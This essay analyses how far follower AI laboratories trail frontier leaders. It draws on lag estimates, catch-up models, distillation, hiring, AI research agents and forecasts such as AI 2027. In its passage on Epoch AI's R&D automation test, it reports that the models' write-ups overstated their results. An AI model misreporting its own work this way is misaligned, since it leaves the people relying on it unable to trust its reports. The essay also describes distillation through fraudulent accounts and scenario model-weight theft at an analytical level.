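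| Weak research | Empty | EleutherAI had not replicated GPT-3 after more than two years |

Strong teams got close to the leader about as quickly with little compute as with a lot. But only followers with a lot of compute overtook it. This fits the arithmetic of the tenfold compute gap, which remains even when the leader and follower share an insight.

The bottom row can't support much of a conclusion. Its only entry, EleutherAI, counts as weak mainly because its members had little experience with very large models when they began. They became much more skilled as they worked, so by the end the collective might belong in the row above.

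The missing case, a group with plenty of chips but no experienced researchers, would be the most informative because it would show whether published methods and compute are enough on their own. Such groups may be rare because anyone able to pay for thousands of chips can usually pay for researchers too.

Research strength and compute are not independent either. In a review of where AI chips have gone since 2022, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the United States has 72 per cent of global compute and China about 10 per cent, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. If a European or Indian project falls short, we can't easily tell whether it needed better researchers or more chips.

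### How far behind followers are in late 2026

The best open-weight models are roughly three to seven months behind the best proprietary ones, depending on the test. Open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for followers because many of the best come from Chinese companies with less compute than the leaders, though some followers keep their models closed.

On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, since Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score at the start of September. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

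These lags grow by a day each day until someone releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in four weeks without changing. A single reading depends a good deal on who has released a model recently, so averages are more useful.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag behind the proprietary frontier of around three months in October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. Epoch AI's later tests of particular skills showed wider gaps. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months in September 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the proprietary frontier.

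Public benchmarks may understate how far followers lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Companies can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and distillation may make this worse if it transfers benchmarked skills better than others.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models are now four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports.

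All these figures compare released models, but as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If leaders hold their best models back for longer than followers do, the true gap is larger than any of these estimates.

### Two explanations for a steady lag

Epoch AI describes the lag of open models as roughly constant. It has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months across releases, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, but it has neither disappeared nor grown without limit. The lag may be steady because the leaders' insights reach followers, but it could equally be steady without any leaks.

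Outsiders can't tell from a steady lag alone how much of a follower's progress comes from leaks. Suppose a follower stays four months behind. The frontier advances by twelve months' worth of progress a year, so the follower must too. Its lag would be the same whether it made all twelve months' worth itself or made eight and gained four from leaks.

Growth in compute makes it quite plausible that a follower could stay a steady distance behind the leader without any leaks. If everyone's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a follower with 44 per cent of the leader's will always be about four months behind. It must improve as fast as the leader but doesn't need to copy anything. Leaks can also produce a steady lag, because in the Nelson–Phelps model a follower that falls further behind has more to copy and so improves faster.

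We could tell the two apart by looking at what happens when leaks become rarer. A year after leaks stopped, the follower that depends on them for four months of progress a year would be eight months behind, while the self-sufficient one would still be four months behind. Leading laboratories have published much less in recent years, and followers have not fallen dramatically further back. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, while the AI Security Institute's estimate fell.

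This is some evidence that followers didn't depend heavily on the leaders' papers. But followers may have made up for the leaders' secrecy by learning as much from other sources. Researchers still change jobs, and American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models.

The evidence from competition among the leaders is just as ambiguous. GPT-4 held the top place on Epoch AI's index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. Insights may now travel faster between the top laboratories, or more laboratories may be able to make frontier advances without help.

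### Leaks that nobody sees

Researchers can't determine by observation how much leaks contribute, because most successful leaks leave no public trace. Cottier left espionage and staff leaks out of his study because they didn't seem to have been relevant so far. That may be right for GPT-3, whose methods were mostly public. But if an employee had secretly told a rival which settings to use, outsiders would have attributed the rival's success to good research.

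Shared arbitrary details might reveal copying, because two teams that solve a problem separately will seldom choose the same odd settings or make the same mistakes. Checking for such matches would require both teams' methods, but leaders don't publish theirs. For example, DeepSeek described how it trained R1, but OpenAI never released its method for o1.

Even if a leak were proven, we wouldn't know how much time it had saved DeepSeek. The Self-Taught Reasoner had been public since 2022, and DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to improve its models' mathematics before o1 appeared. Without OpenAI's example, DeepSeek might have taken two months longer to build a reasoning model, or two years longer, and the release dates are consistent with either.

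The record is even less informative about weak followers. A weak laboratory that received a leak and failed to use it would have strong reason not to disclose the failure. One that used a leak to go from very poor models to mediocre ones would have gained from it but would not appear on a chart of the frontier.

An experiment could separate the effect of an insight from the effect of a team's ability. Researchers would give the insight to some teams, withhold it from others of equal ability, and repeat the comparison with weaker teams and smaller budgets. Leading laboratories are unlikely to share their secrets for such a trial, but AI agents working on research problems could replace the teams.

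## Substitutes for a missing research team

Germany's early industrialists lacked private capital and relied on banks instead, and a weak AI follower might likewise find a substitute for a research team. It could hire researchers after a leak, copy a rival's finished model without learning how the rival built it, or have AI systems do the research. If any of these works for a follower with little capacity of its own, the argument that leaks help only strong followers loses its most important premise. But a substitute may also require capacity. In Russia the substitute was the state, which had to be able to run a railway programme.

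### Hiring after the leak

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could quickly buy absorptive capacity, whether through recruits, consultants or takeovers, when the new knowledge has to fit in with the firm's other work. An excellent engineer who is new to the firm may not know which of its systems are unreliable, what her method would disrupt, or whom to ask. Much of this is tacit, and people learn it only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite Lee and Allen, who found that new technical staff took considerable time to become integrated, especially those working on products and processes.

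Some people also need to know both the new techniques and the firm's own problems. A firm can't rely on outside experts and longtime employees working separately, because someone has to see that a new technique solves a problem peculiar to the firm. AT&T's Bell Labs used this argument to justify keeping its research inside the telephone company instead of contracting it out.

A laboratory that recruits someone to explain a leaked training method must already have engineers who can tell her how its data and software work, and who understand her advice well enough to act on it. It also has to pick the right person, and a company with no researchers may struggle to tell an excellent candidate from a merely confident one.

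These reasons apply less to a new company. It has few old routines for a recruit to learn, and can design its systems around the people it hires. That may help explain how DeepSeek got so far in two years.

### What AI workers bring with them

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tested whether firms benefit from hiring each other's AI workers. They searched the job titles and descriptions in about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related terms, identified about 1.2 million AI workers, and traced their moves between employers. Their sample of hiring firms contains 3,502 companies listed on US stock markets, of which 2,189 had recruited AI workers from other firms.

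Their main measure, the *AI pool*, describes where a company's AI recruits came from:

AI pool = Σ (AI workers as a share of source firm i's staff) × (share of the company's AI recruits who came from firm i)

Wang and colleagues defined a company's AI pool as the average share of staff working on AI at the firms its hires came from, counting moves over the previous five years. A company that hired three people from a firm where 4 per cent of the staff worked on AI, and one from a firm where 0.4 per cent did, would have an AI pool of 3.1 per cent. They then related each company's sales to its AI pool, holding constant its materials, capital, AI workers, other workers, industry and the year.

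Companies with a larger AI pool sold more from the same inputs. Wang and colleagues put the contribution at around 0.5 per cent. Since their equation uses logarithms on both sides, this seems to mean that doubling the AI pool goes with about 0.35 per cent more sales. Earlier studies found a contribution of 2 to 3 per cent for information technology (IT) workers in general, but IT workers made up about 2 per cent of the workforce, while AI workers made up 0.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the spillover per worker is two to three times larger for AI.

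How the source firm worked seemed to matter a great deal. Recruits contributed more if they came from firms with flat hierarchies or firms that rapidly built prototypes and tested them on users. Once the equation included either trait, the AI pool was no longer statistically significant. People from such firms tended to have broader jobs and received larger pay rises when they moved. The companies that hired them also obtained patents and trademarks faster. Wang and colleagues think these workers had learned how to make AI work in practice, which is rarely written down.

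Their measure of flatness is doubtful, however. They divide a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, which they cap at twelve. A company with 120,000 employees and twelve levels therefore scores 10,000, while one with 50 employees and five levels scores 10, yet the larger company is unlikely to be a thousand times flatter. The measure may largely reflect size, in which case the best recruits came from big firms, as earlier research had found for IT.

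Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a well-run company may both attract people from AI-intensive employers and sell more for other reasons. Wang and colleagues compared companies within an industry rather than tracking changes within each company, so lasting differences in company quality could affect the result. They tried two instrumental variables, the strictness of noncompete enforcement in the recruits' home states and the source firms' hiring pattern. Both supported the main finding, but the estimates grew enough that Wang and colleagues rely only on their direction.

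The study is evidence that firms can gain useful AI knowledge by hiring, and that what they gain depends on where the recruit learned it. It is much weaker evidence that a firm with little AI expertise can use that knowledge. Testing this would require checking whether similar recruits helped companies more when those companies already had many AI workers, but Wang and colleagues examined the traits of the firms people left, not the firms they joined. Because the study used a five-year window, it also can't distinguish a recruit who took three years to become useful from one who took three weeks.

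### Meta's attempt to buy its way back

Meta tried hiring on a scale that almost no other follower could afford. Wang and colleagues recount that after Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, Meta reportedly offered leading researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work that began around August 2025. That October, Meta cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division. Wang and colleagues take the cuts as a sign that top talent alone does not make an organisation capable, but the cuts could also have been part of replacing the old organisation with a new one.

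The first result came in April, eight months into the overhaul. *Muse Spark* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked Meta's new model behind only those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had narrowed the gap by September. *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the most capable version of that model 62 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, against 66 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

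In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, trained at its gigawatt-scale data centre, Prometheus. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI laboratory, called the new family "true frontier models" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). But in independent testing by Artificial Analysis, Muse Wonder scored 44 points (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), while Anthropic's November model scored 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

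Meta's models improved between September and November. According to Sebastian Raschka's records, the index moved from version 4.3.2 to the much harder version 5.0 around the end of October. The September model scores 37 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, so Muse Wonder was a seven-point improvement. Because the index changed, we also can't conclude that Meta's deficit grew from 4 points to 21.

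The comparison with Fable 5.2 is also slightly unfair to Meta. The score of 44 is for the standard Muse Wonder, not the more capable Muse Wonder Full, and Fable 5.2 came out a few weeks later and cost almost four times as much per task in the test. Even so, a 21-point gap is large, and Meta's shortage of chips, if any, was too small to explain it.

Meta's recovery weakens the view that a firm cannot buy absorptive capacity quickly. Within about a year, new people, money and compute brought its stalled programme to within a few points of the leader on the test then in use. However, Meta hasn't caught the leader, and it was never a weak follower. In 2024 it was only 71 days behind the frontier, and its new recruits joined a company that already had experienced engineers, data and enormous data centres. A company with none of these could not expect the same result from the same recruits.

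A follower would also have trouble hiring researchers. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers may also prefer to work where they have more compute and better colleagues. The followers that most need researchers therefore have the most trouble hiring them.

### Copying the product instead of the idea

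A follower might do without researchers who understand a rival's methods by copying what the rival's model does. In *distillation*, the follower writes a large set of questions, collects answers from the rival's stronger model (the teacher), throws out the bad ones, and trains its own model (the student) to produce the rest. If the teacher's reasoning is visible, the student can learn from that too.

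Strictly speaking, distillation means training the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal all of these probabilities, so rivals train on the text the model generates instead. Most people call this distillation too, though Epoch AI points out that the term is inaccurate.

DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table shows their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students; MATH, a set of competition problems; and the hardest questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

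| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The larger students kept most of R1's ability. The smallest did well on MATH, but its AIME score was just over a third of R1's, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions. A distilled model still has to be big enough to hold what it learns, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundredth of the teacher's size could keep the same broad range of abilities.

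*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also compares training a smaller model on R1's answers with applying R1's training method to it directly. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained by large-scale reinforcement learning as R1 was, scored 47.0 per cent on AIME and 55.0 per cent on GPQA. A model of the same size trained only on R1's answers scored 72.6 and 62.1 per cent. So a developer that could afford only a model of this size would have done better with R1's outputs than with its method, even with the expertise of the team that created it. This is only one comparison at one size, and later reinforcement learning methods may have narrowed the difference.

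### How much distillation saves

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but stresses that the evidence is patchy. The Qwen students needed several times less compute in their main training run than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less than ordinary models with the same MATH score. This large gap suggests that distillation transfers some skills much more easily than others, so relying on a single benchmark can be badly misleading.

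Evidence from a wider range of tests suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation in this case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they are distilled from, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that depend on recalling many facts.

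Collecting enough text for distillation is not difficult. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in a main training run.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also alleged that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which would let Claude act as the judge in reinforcement learning.

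Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't check how it identified the accounts. If its figures are right, the companies copied very different amounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what it takes to distil R1. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have obtained little more than one billion, which is too little to explain much of its success unless those tokens were unusually valuable.

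### Why copying helps most at the bottom

Distillation helps a follower more the further its own model is below the teacher, and it does nothing for the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader has 100 units of effective compute, a strong follower has 50 and a weak follower has 5. If distillation can quadruple a follower's effective compute but cannot take its model past the teacher, the weak follower rises to 20, while the strong follower can reach only 100 and so gains at most twofold. This ceiling is why distillation favours weaker followers, at least among those able to train a reasonably large student.

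A student model can do better than its teacher at a particular task, for instance by learning from several teachers or by continuing with reinforcement learning. But going further means finding good problems, building ways to grade the answers and running many attempts, which takes the research team the follower was trying to do without. Epoch AI expects followers to need this kind of training anyway, because a model learns to reason in a wide range of settings largely by trial and error.

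The follower must also wait for the leader to release a model. If the leader sells its best model only to selected customers or keeps it for its own staff, the follower can't train on its outputs. Hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, makes the outputs less useful for training.

Open-weight models make copying easier still. A follower can download the trained parameters, run the model immediately and adapt it to its own purposes. This takes only a few competent engineers and enough chips, though the chips can be an obstacle. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but a computer running it at full speed has to keep all of them in memory.

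Distillation and open-weight models can let a weak laboratory sell a capable product, but they do not give it the capacity to use a leaked insight. The laboratory is no better able to understand the leader's training code than before. This may not matter to its users, but the laboratory will need a newer model to distill or build on when the frontier advances.

However, open weights can make some leaks usable by a weaker follower. If the leaked method applies after the main training run, the follower can try it on a downloaded model instead of paying for its own main run. For example, a small team could have used a downloaded model to experiment with a new way of teaching models to reason. But to benefit from a leaked change to a model's architecture, the follower would usually have to train a new model from scratch. How strong a follower has to be therefore depends partly on what others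 have already released openly.

### AI systems that absorb knowledge

AI systems that can do research themselves pose the most serious challenge to the premise. In *Minds and machines* (2026), Pedota points out that researchers studying absorptive capacity assumed for three decades that only people learn. People learn by linking new ideas to old ones, whereas AI systems extract patterns from large amounts of data, so they give a firm another way to take in outside knowledge.

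Pedota organises the argument around three functions that earlier researchers identified. A firm has to scan its surroundings for valuable knowledge, process that knowledge and combine it with what it already knows, and pass the result to whoever can use it. AI can help with all three by searching more widely and more often than people can, finding patterns that nobody told it to look for, and carrying information between departments.

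If a laboratory had obtained a million lines of a rival's code, an AI system could read the code in hours, explain it, and suggest which parts were new. A team too small to have specialists in every area could then ask the system about the areas it didn't know.

But Pedota, drawing on a review of earlier research and interviews at eight companies built around AI, argues that using AI well also requires absorptive capacity. A firm needs people who can build or adjust AI systems and interpret their output, managers who can fit the systems into its work, and suitable data. These accumulate over time, so a firm that already uses AI well is better placed to benefit from the next system. Pedota's account therefore modifies Cohen and Levinthal's theory without overturning it.

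Pedota's account fits older AI systems better than today's. It is about a firm that trains algorithms on its own data, whereas a language model has already been trained on much of the published AI research when a firm starts using it. The model therefore has the kind of prior related knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm had to build up over years, and a follower can rent it. A follower can't rent knowledge of its own systems, but it can give an AI agent access to its code and records so that the agent can learn how those systems work. Experiments are needed to determine whether such an agent can turn an idea into a working method.

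### Experiments that hand agents the idea

*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues at OpenAI, tested whether agents could reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agents received the complete papers but had to write all the code themselves, without looking at the original code. The original authors helped divide each paper into smaller requirements, 8,316 in total, so that an agent could earn credit for partial success. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored an average of 21.0 per cent.

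People with or working towards doctorates in machine learning also tried three of the papers. Their best attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, against 26.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1 on the same papers. The model was ahead in the early hours because it wrote code quickly, but the people overtook it after about a day. The agents were much better at writing code than at getting all of it to run and produce the paper's results, so in Cohen and Levinthal's terms they could assimilate much of a paper but apply rather little of it.

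Later systems quickly got better at writing the code, which is the easier part. In 2025, researchers at the University of Hong Kong reported that their agent system, DeepCode, scored 75.9 per cent on the code for the same three papers, ahead of the human experts' 72.4 per cent. That version of the test grades the code without running it, so it doesn't show that DeepCode could reproduce the papers' results.

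Zhao, Magka, Jiang and colleagues at Meta ran an experiment that separates the value of an idea from the ability to use it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) is based on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three and published the code for each record. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, an agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the speed-up achieved in the next.

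In some trials, the agent got no information about the next improvement. In others, it received a hint in the form of a short description, an outline of the code, or a text resembling a research paper. These correspond roughly to leaks of different richness. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

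If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and an agent reached 9.2, the agent recovered 40 per cent of the gain. Without hints, the agents recovered less than a fifth on average. With hints, the best recovered much more, but still less than half.

The hints clearly helped agents that could not find the improvements alone, which suggests that a leak can be useful even to a weak researcher. Yet agents that were told what to do and started from working code still missed most of the benefit, because they could not get the details right even with enough compute for the job.

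The agents in these tests used models from late 2024 and early 2025, which are very weak by current standards. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, tested newer models on a harder task, which was to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated these results, which would be a particular problem for a follower with nobody able to check them.

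Two still newer models already knew of the human method when they attempted the task. They did better but did not fully solve it.

Unlike release dates and research budgets, that result is direct evidence on absorptive capacity. A company that fails to match a rival may never have learned the rival's secret, or may have learned it but been unable to use it. Here the models had the knowledge, so a lack of information can't account for their whole shortfall. They were also limited by something else, such as skill in choosing settings, persistence in testing, or the judgement to see that an early attempt was not good enough.

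We can't tell from this result how much the knowledge helped, because the models that had it were also newer and probably more able. Separating the two effects would require giving the method to the older models as well, or somehow hiding it from the newer ones. Knowing of a method is also less than having full instructions for it. A model that had only come across the method in its training data may have been closer to someone who had read a good summary than to someone with the original code.

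Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a broader kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), giving them two questions that other researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be demanding judges of work on their own subject. Still, the results fit the other experiments. A follower can now have AI do much of the programming, but research judgement is harder to get.

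In Cottier's study of GPT-3, a follower needed people who could write and run the code for a very large model. A follower today may need fewer such people, and its main need may be someone who can tell whether an experiment tests the right thing and whether to believe the result. That person is likely to be an experienced researcher, so the premise still holds in a narrower form. It could fail altogether if the models' judgement improves as quickly as their programming has.

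### Who gains more from AI researchers

The leader and every follower can use AI agents, so agents help a weak follower catch up only if they help it more than they help the others.

Suppose that testing a leaked method takes 40 hours of engineering and 10 hours of judgement, and that everyone works a 40-hour week. A weak laboratory with 5 researchers can test 4 methods a week, and a strong one with 100 can test 80. If agents take over the engineering, each method needs only 10 hours of a researcher's time, so the weak laboratory can test 20 a week and the strong one 400. Both test five times as many methods as before, and the strong laboratory still tests 20 times as many as the weak one.

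If agents could supply the judgement too, the number of researchers would no longer limit either laboratory. Each could test as many methods as its compute allowed, counting the compute needed to run both the agents and their experiments. If the strong laboratory had ten times as much compute, its advantage would fall from 20 times to ten. A follower with plenty of chips and hardly any researchers would gain the most, but the record of past catch-up attempts includes no follower of this kind.

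AI systems that can do research well would therefore make a follower less dependent on having its own research team and more dependent on compute. They would do little for a follower that had neither a team nor compute.

Laboratories won't all have equally good agents. A leader can use its newest models before it sells them, while a follower has to rent what is on the market or download an open-weight model that is some months older. Epoch AI adds that leaders can run more copies of the best systems. In April 2026 it thought the resulting boost to their research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the agents that let a weak follower understand last year's secrets could also help the leader produce new ones faster.

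## When the leader's own research speeds up

In the examples so far, the frontier has advanced at a steady rate. But AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and they may take over much of the remaining research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), preliminary evidence suggests that this could compress years of advances into months or less.

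When the leader's own research speeds up, a follower's *gap* and *lag* can move in opposite directions. The gap is how much better the leader's technology is than the follower's today, and the lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

### A shorter lag and a larger gap

In the Nelson–Phelps model, a follower settles at φ/(φ + λ) of the frontier, where φ is its catch-up rate and λ is the frontier's growth rate. The quick laboratory in the earlier example had φ = 2.2 and settled at two thirds of the frontier, 4.4 months behind, when the frontier was tripling every year (λ = 1.1). If AI doubles λ to 2.2, the laboratory drops to half of the frontier, but its lag shrinks to 3.8 months.

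The leader's technology is 1 + λ/φ times as good as the follower's, and the lag in years is ln(1 + λ/φ)/λ. The table applies these formulas to the same laboratory at four speeds.

| λ | Frontier's improvement in a year | Follower's level | Leader's advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3-fold | 67% | 1.5 times | 4.4 months |
| 2.2 | 9-fold | 50% | 2 times | 3.8 months |
| 5.5 | 245-fold | 29% | 3.5 times | 2.7 months |
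| 11 | 60,000-fold | 17% | 6 times | 2.0 months |

(Nobody should expect the last rate to continue for a whole year.)

The lag shrinks because the follower also speeds up when it has a larger backlog to copy. But each month of lag now contains more progress. At the old rate, a lag of 4.4 months made the leader's technology 50 per cent better than the follower's. At the doubled rate, a lag of 3.8 months makes it 100 per cent better. The gap between their systems on the same day is what matters if the two laboratories are competing for customers, or if one is defending a network against the other's AI. The lag is more useful to a government that wants to know how soon a dangerous capability will spread.

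Slower followers lose proportionally more. The laboratory with φ = 0.55 falls from a third of the frontier to a fifth, a drop of 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the faster laboratory. To keep its old position, either laboratory would have to double φ, by absorbing twice as fast or receiving far more leaks.

A follower that stays the same number of months behind the leader can still face a growing gap in capability. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a period in which the leader goes from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with the second half of the distance covered in about the last three. By Gan's equations, a six-month lag amounts to about 6 per cent of the total distance at the start of the period and about 71 per cent at the end.

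The lag does not always shrink when the leader speeds up. In a simpler version of Gan's model, the leader advances at a constant speed ν, while each month the follower's own research contributes a fixed amount a and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap. The gap then settles at (ν − a)/δ. If δ is 10.6 per cent a month, as Gan estimates, and the follower's research contributes one point a month, a leader advancing by two points a month settles 9.4 points, or 4.7 months, ahead. A leader advancing by four points a month settles 28 points, or 7.1 months, ahead. The follower falls further behind in both points and months because its own research supplies only a quarter of its progress, down from half.

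### Falling below the threshold without getting weaker

In the logistic model, a faster leader can leave a follower behind permanently. The strong follower in the earlier example, with an innovation rate of g = 0.5 and a catch-up rate of c = 0.9, could hold its position at a third of the frontier while the leader grew at g_m = 1.1. If AI raises g_m to 1.5, the follower falls below the catch-up threshold even with the same researchers, chips and supply of leaks, because it can never grow faster than 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4.

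The follower declines permanently, from 33 per cent of the frontier to 23 per cent after one year, 14 per cent after three and 4 per cent after ten. Its technology still improves faster than before, because it has more to copy. Its lag shortens from 12 months to 11.6 in the first year, which could be mistaken for a slight recovery, but grows to nearly 16 months after the third.

If leaks double its catch-up rate to 1.8, the follower settles at (1.8 + 0.5 − 1.5)/1.8, or 44 per cent of the frontier. With the same leaks and the slower leader, it would have settled at 67 per cent. Leaks become more important to this follower, because without them it would keep falling further behind, but they no longer bring it as close to the frontier.

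When the leader accelerates, a laboratory can do everything as well as it did last year and no longer have enough capacity to keep up. The exponential form of the model, however, has no capacity threshold, and under it the same follower without the extra leaks would fall only from 60 to 47 per cent.

These results depend on three assumptions.

The first is that the leader's growth rate rises once and then stays constant. If better AI keeps speeding up the leader's research, the threshold keeps rising, and a follower that keeps up after the first acceleration may fall behind after the next.

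The calculations also assume that the follower does not accelerate. If AI raised the follower's rate of innovation by the same 0.4, to 0.9, the follower would return to a third of the frontier. If AI multiplied every laboratory's rates of innovation and catch-up by the same factor, the laboratories would keep their relative positions and their lags would shrink by that factor. But followers will probably speed up by less than the leader, because they usually have fewer and older agents.

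Finally, the models place no physical limit on the leader's progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) gives the example of a field in which human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years. AI working a hundred times faster would reach that point in 18 to 37 days. The frontier would then stand still, and the quick laboratory in our example would halve its gap every four months. A limit that the leader reaches soon therefore favours followers, unless the leader has used its brief advantage to stop them.

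### How forecasts treat leaks and followers

Some of the best-known forecasts of rapid AI progress have no follower in them. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, use four main parameters:

- the initial speed-up when AI fully automates AI research;
- the returns to further software research;
- the distance to the limits of software improvement;
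- the diminishing returns to having more researchers work in parallel.

All four describe a single research effort. Absorptive capacity does not appear, because there is nobody to absorb anything.

The same is true of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from the group behind AI 2027. Its first milestone, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it, is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. A forecaster can reasonably ignore followers when estimating when the frontier will reach some level, but the resulting forecast can't be used to judge whether the leader will be alone when it gets there.

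*AI 2027* includes followers and assumes that their absorptive capacity matters. In the scenario, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but the secrets "aren't very useful" because Russia has no notable AI project of its own. This is close to the no-gain reading of the argument about strong followers. It is a plausible guess, but the scenario contains no evidence for it.

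China, by contrast, can use what it steals. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain, in mid-2026. Chinese spies give it secrets and, in February 2027, the weights of a model that can do much of the work of AI research. The stolen model provides DeepCent with research labour as well as a product. DeepCent still advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute.

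By August 2027 China's lag is down to two months, but AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25 times as fast and DeepCent's only ten times. Here too, the two-month lag is a larger disadvantage than the earlier six-month lag because it represents more research progress. In 2026 AI made OpenBrain's research 1.5 to 2 times as fast, so a six-month lag equaled 9 to 12 months of progress at the ordinary human pace. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so a two-month lag equals 20 to 50 months of progress at that pace.

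The scenario's security supplement estimates how many of the leader's employees leak secrets, but not how much a given amount of stolen secrets speeds up DeepCent. Dean starts by assuming that about 0.5 per cent of the leader's employees with access to recent secrets are passing them to the other side, roughly the rate among important staff on the Manhattan Project. The share peaks at 1 per cent in 2026. The number of employees with such access then falls from around 2,000 to 200 during 2027, and to about 100 by the end of the year. China loses its last spy in August 2027.

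In Gan's model, diffusion is a parameter, and it supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Halving diffusion would lengthen the time the follower needs to catch a leader that stops completely from 12 months to 14.9. Gan inferred the 81 per cent, rather than measuring it, mostly from two figures in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*: a lead of four to eight months, and about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The share is sensitive to the lead. In Gan's constant-speed version, it is 94 per cent if the lead is four months and 58 per cent if the lead is eight.

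The diffusion rate also does not depend on how capable the follower is. In Gan's baseline, the follower does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its compute, yet it closes a tenth of the gap every month. Cohen and Levinthal would expect a laboratory that did so little research to absorb far less. When Gan models followers that do more research of their own, Gan holds their initial speed constant, so their diffusion rates fall. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of compute, but it reverses the relationship that absorptive capacity implies.

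*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies rather than two laboratories, and tracks the gaps between them in AI technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Diffusion of technology is one of the forces that can close these gaps. The paper lists constant parameters among its simplifying assumptions, so any absorptive capacity in the model is fixed. A follower doesn't become better at absorbing technology as it gains experience, or worse as it falls behind.

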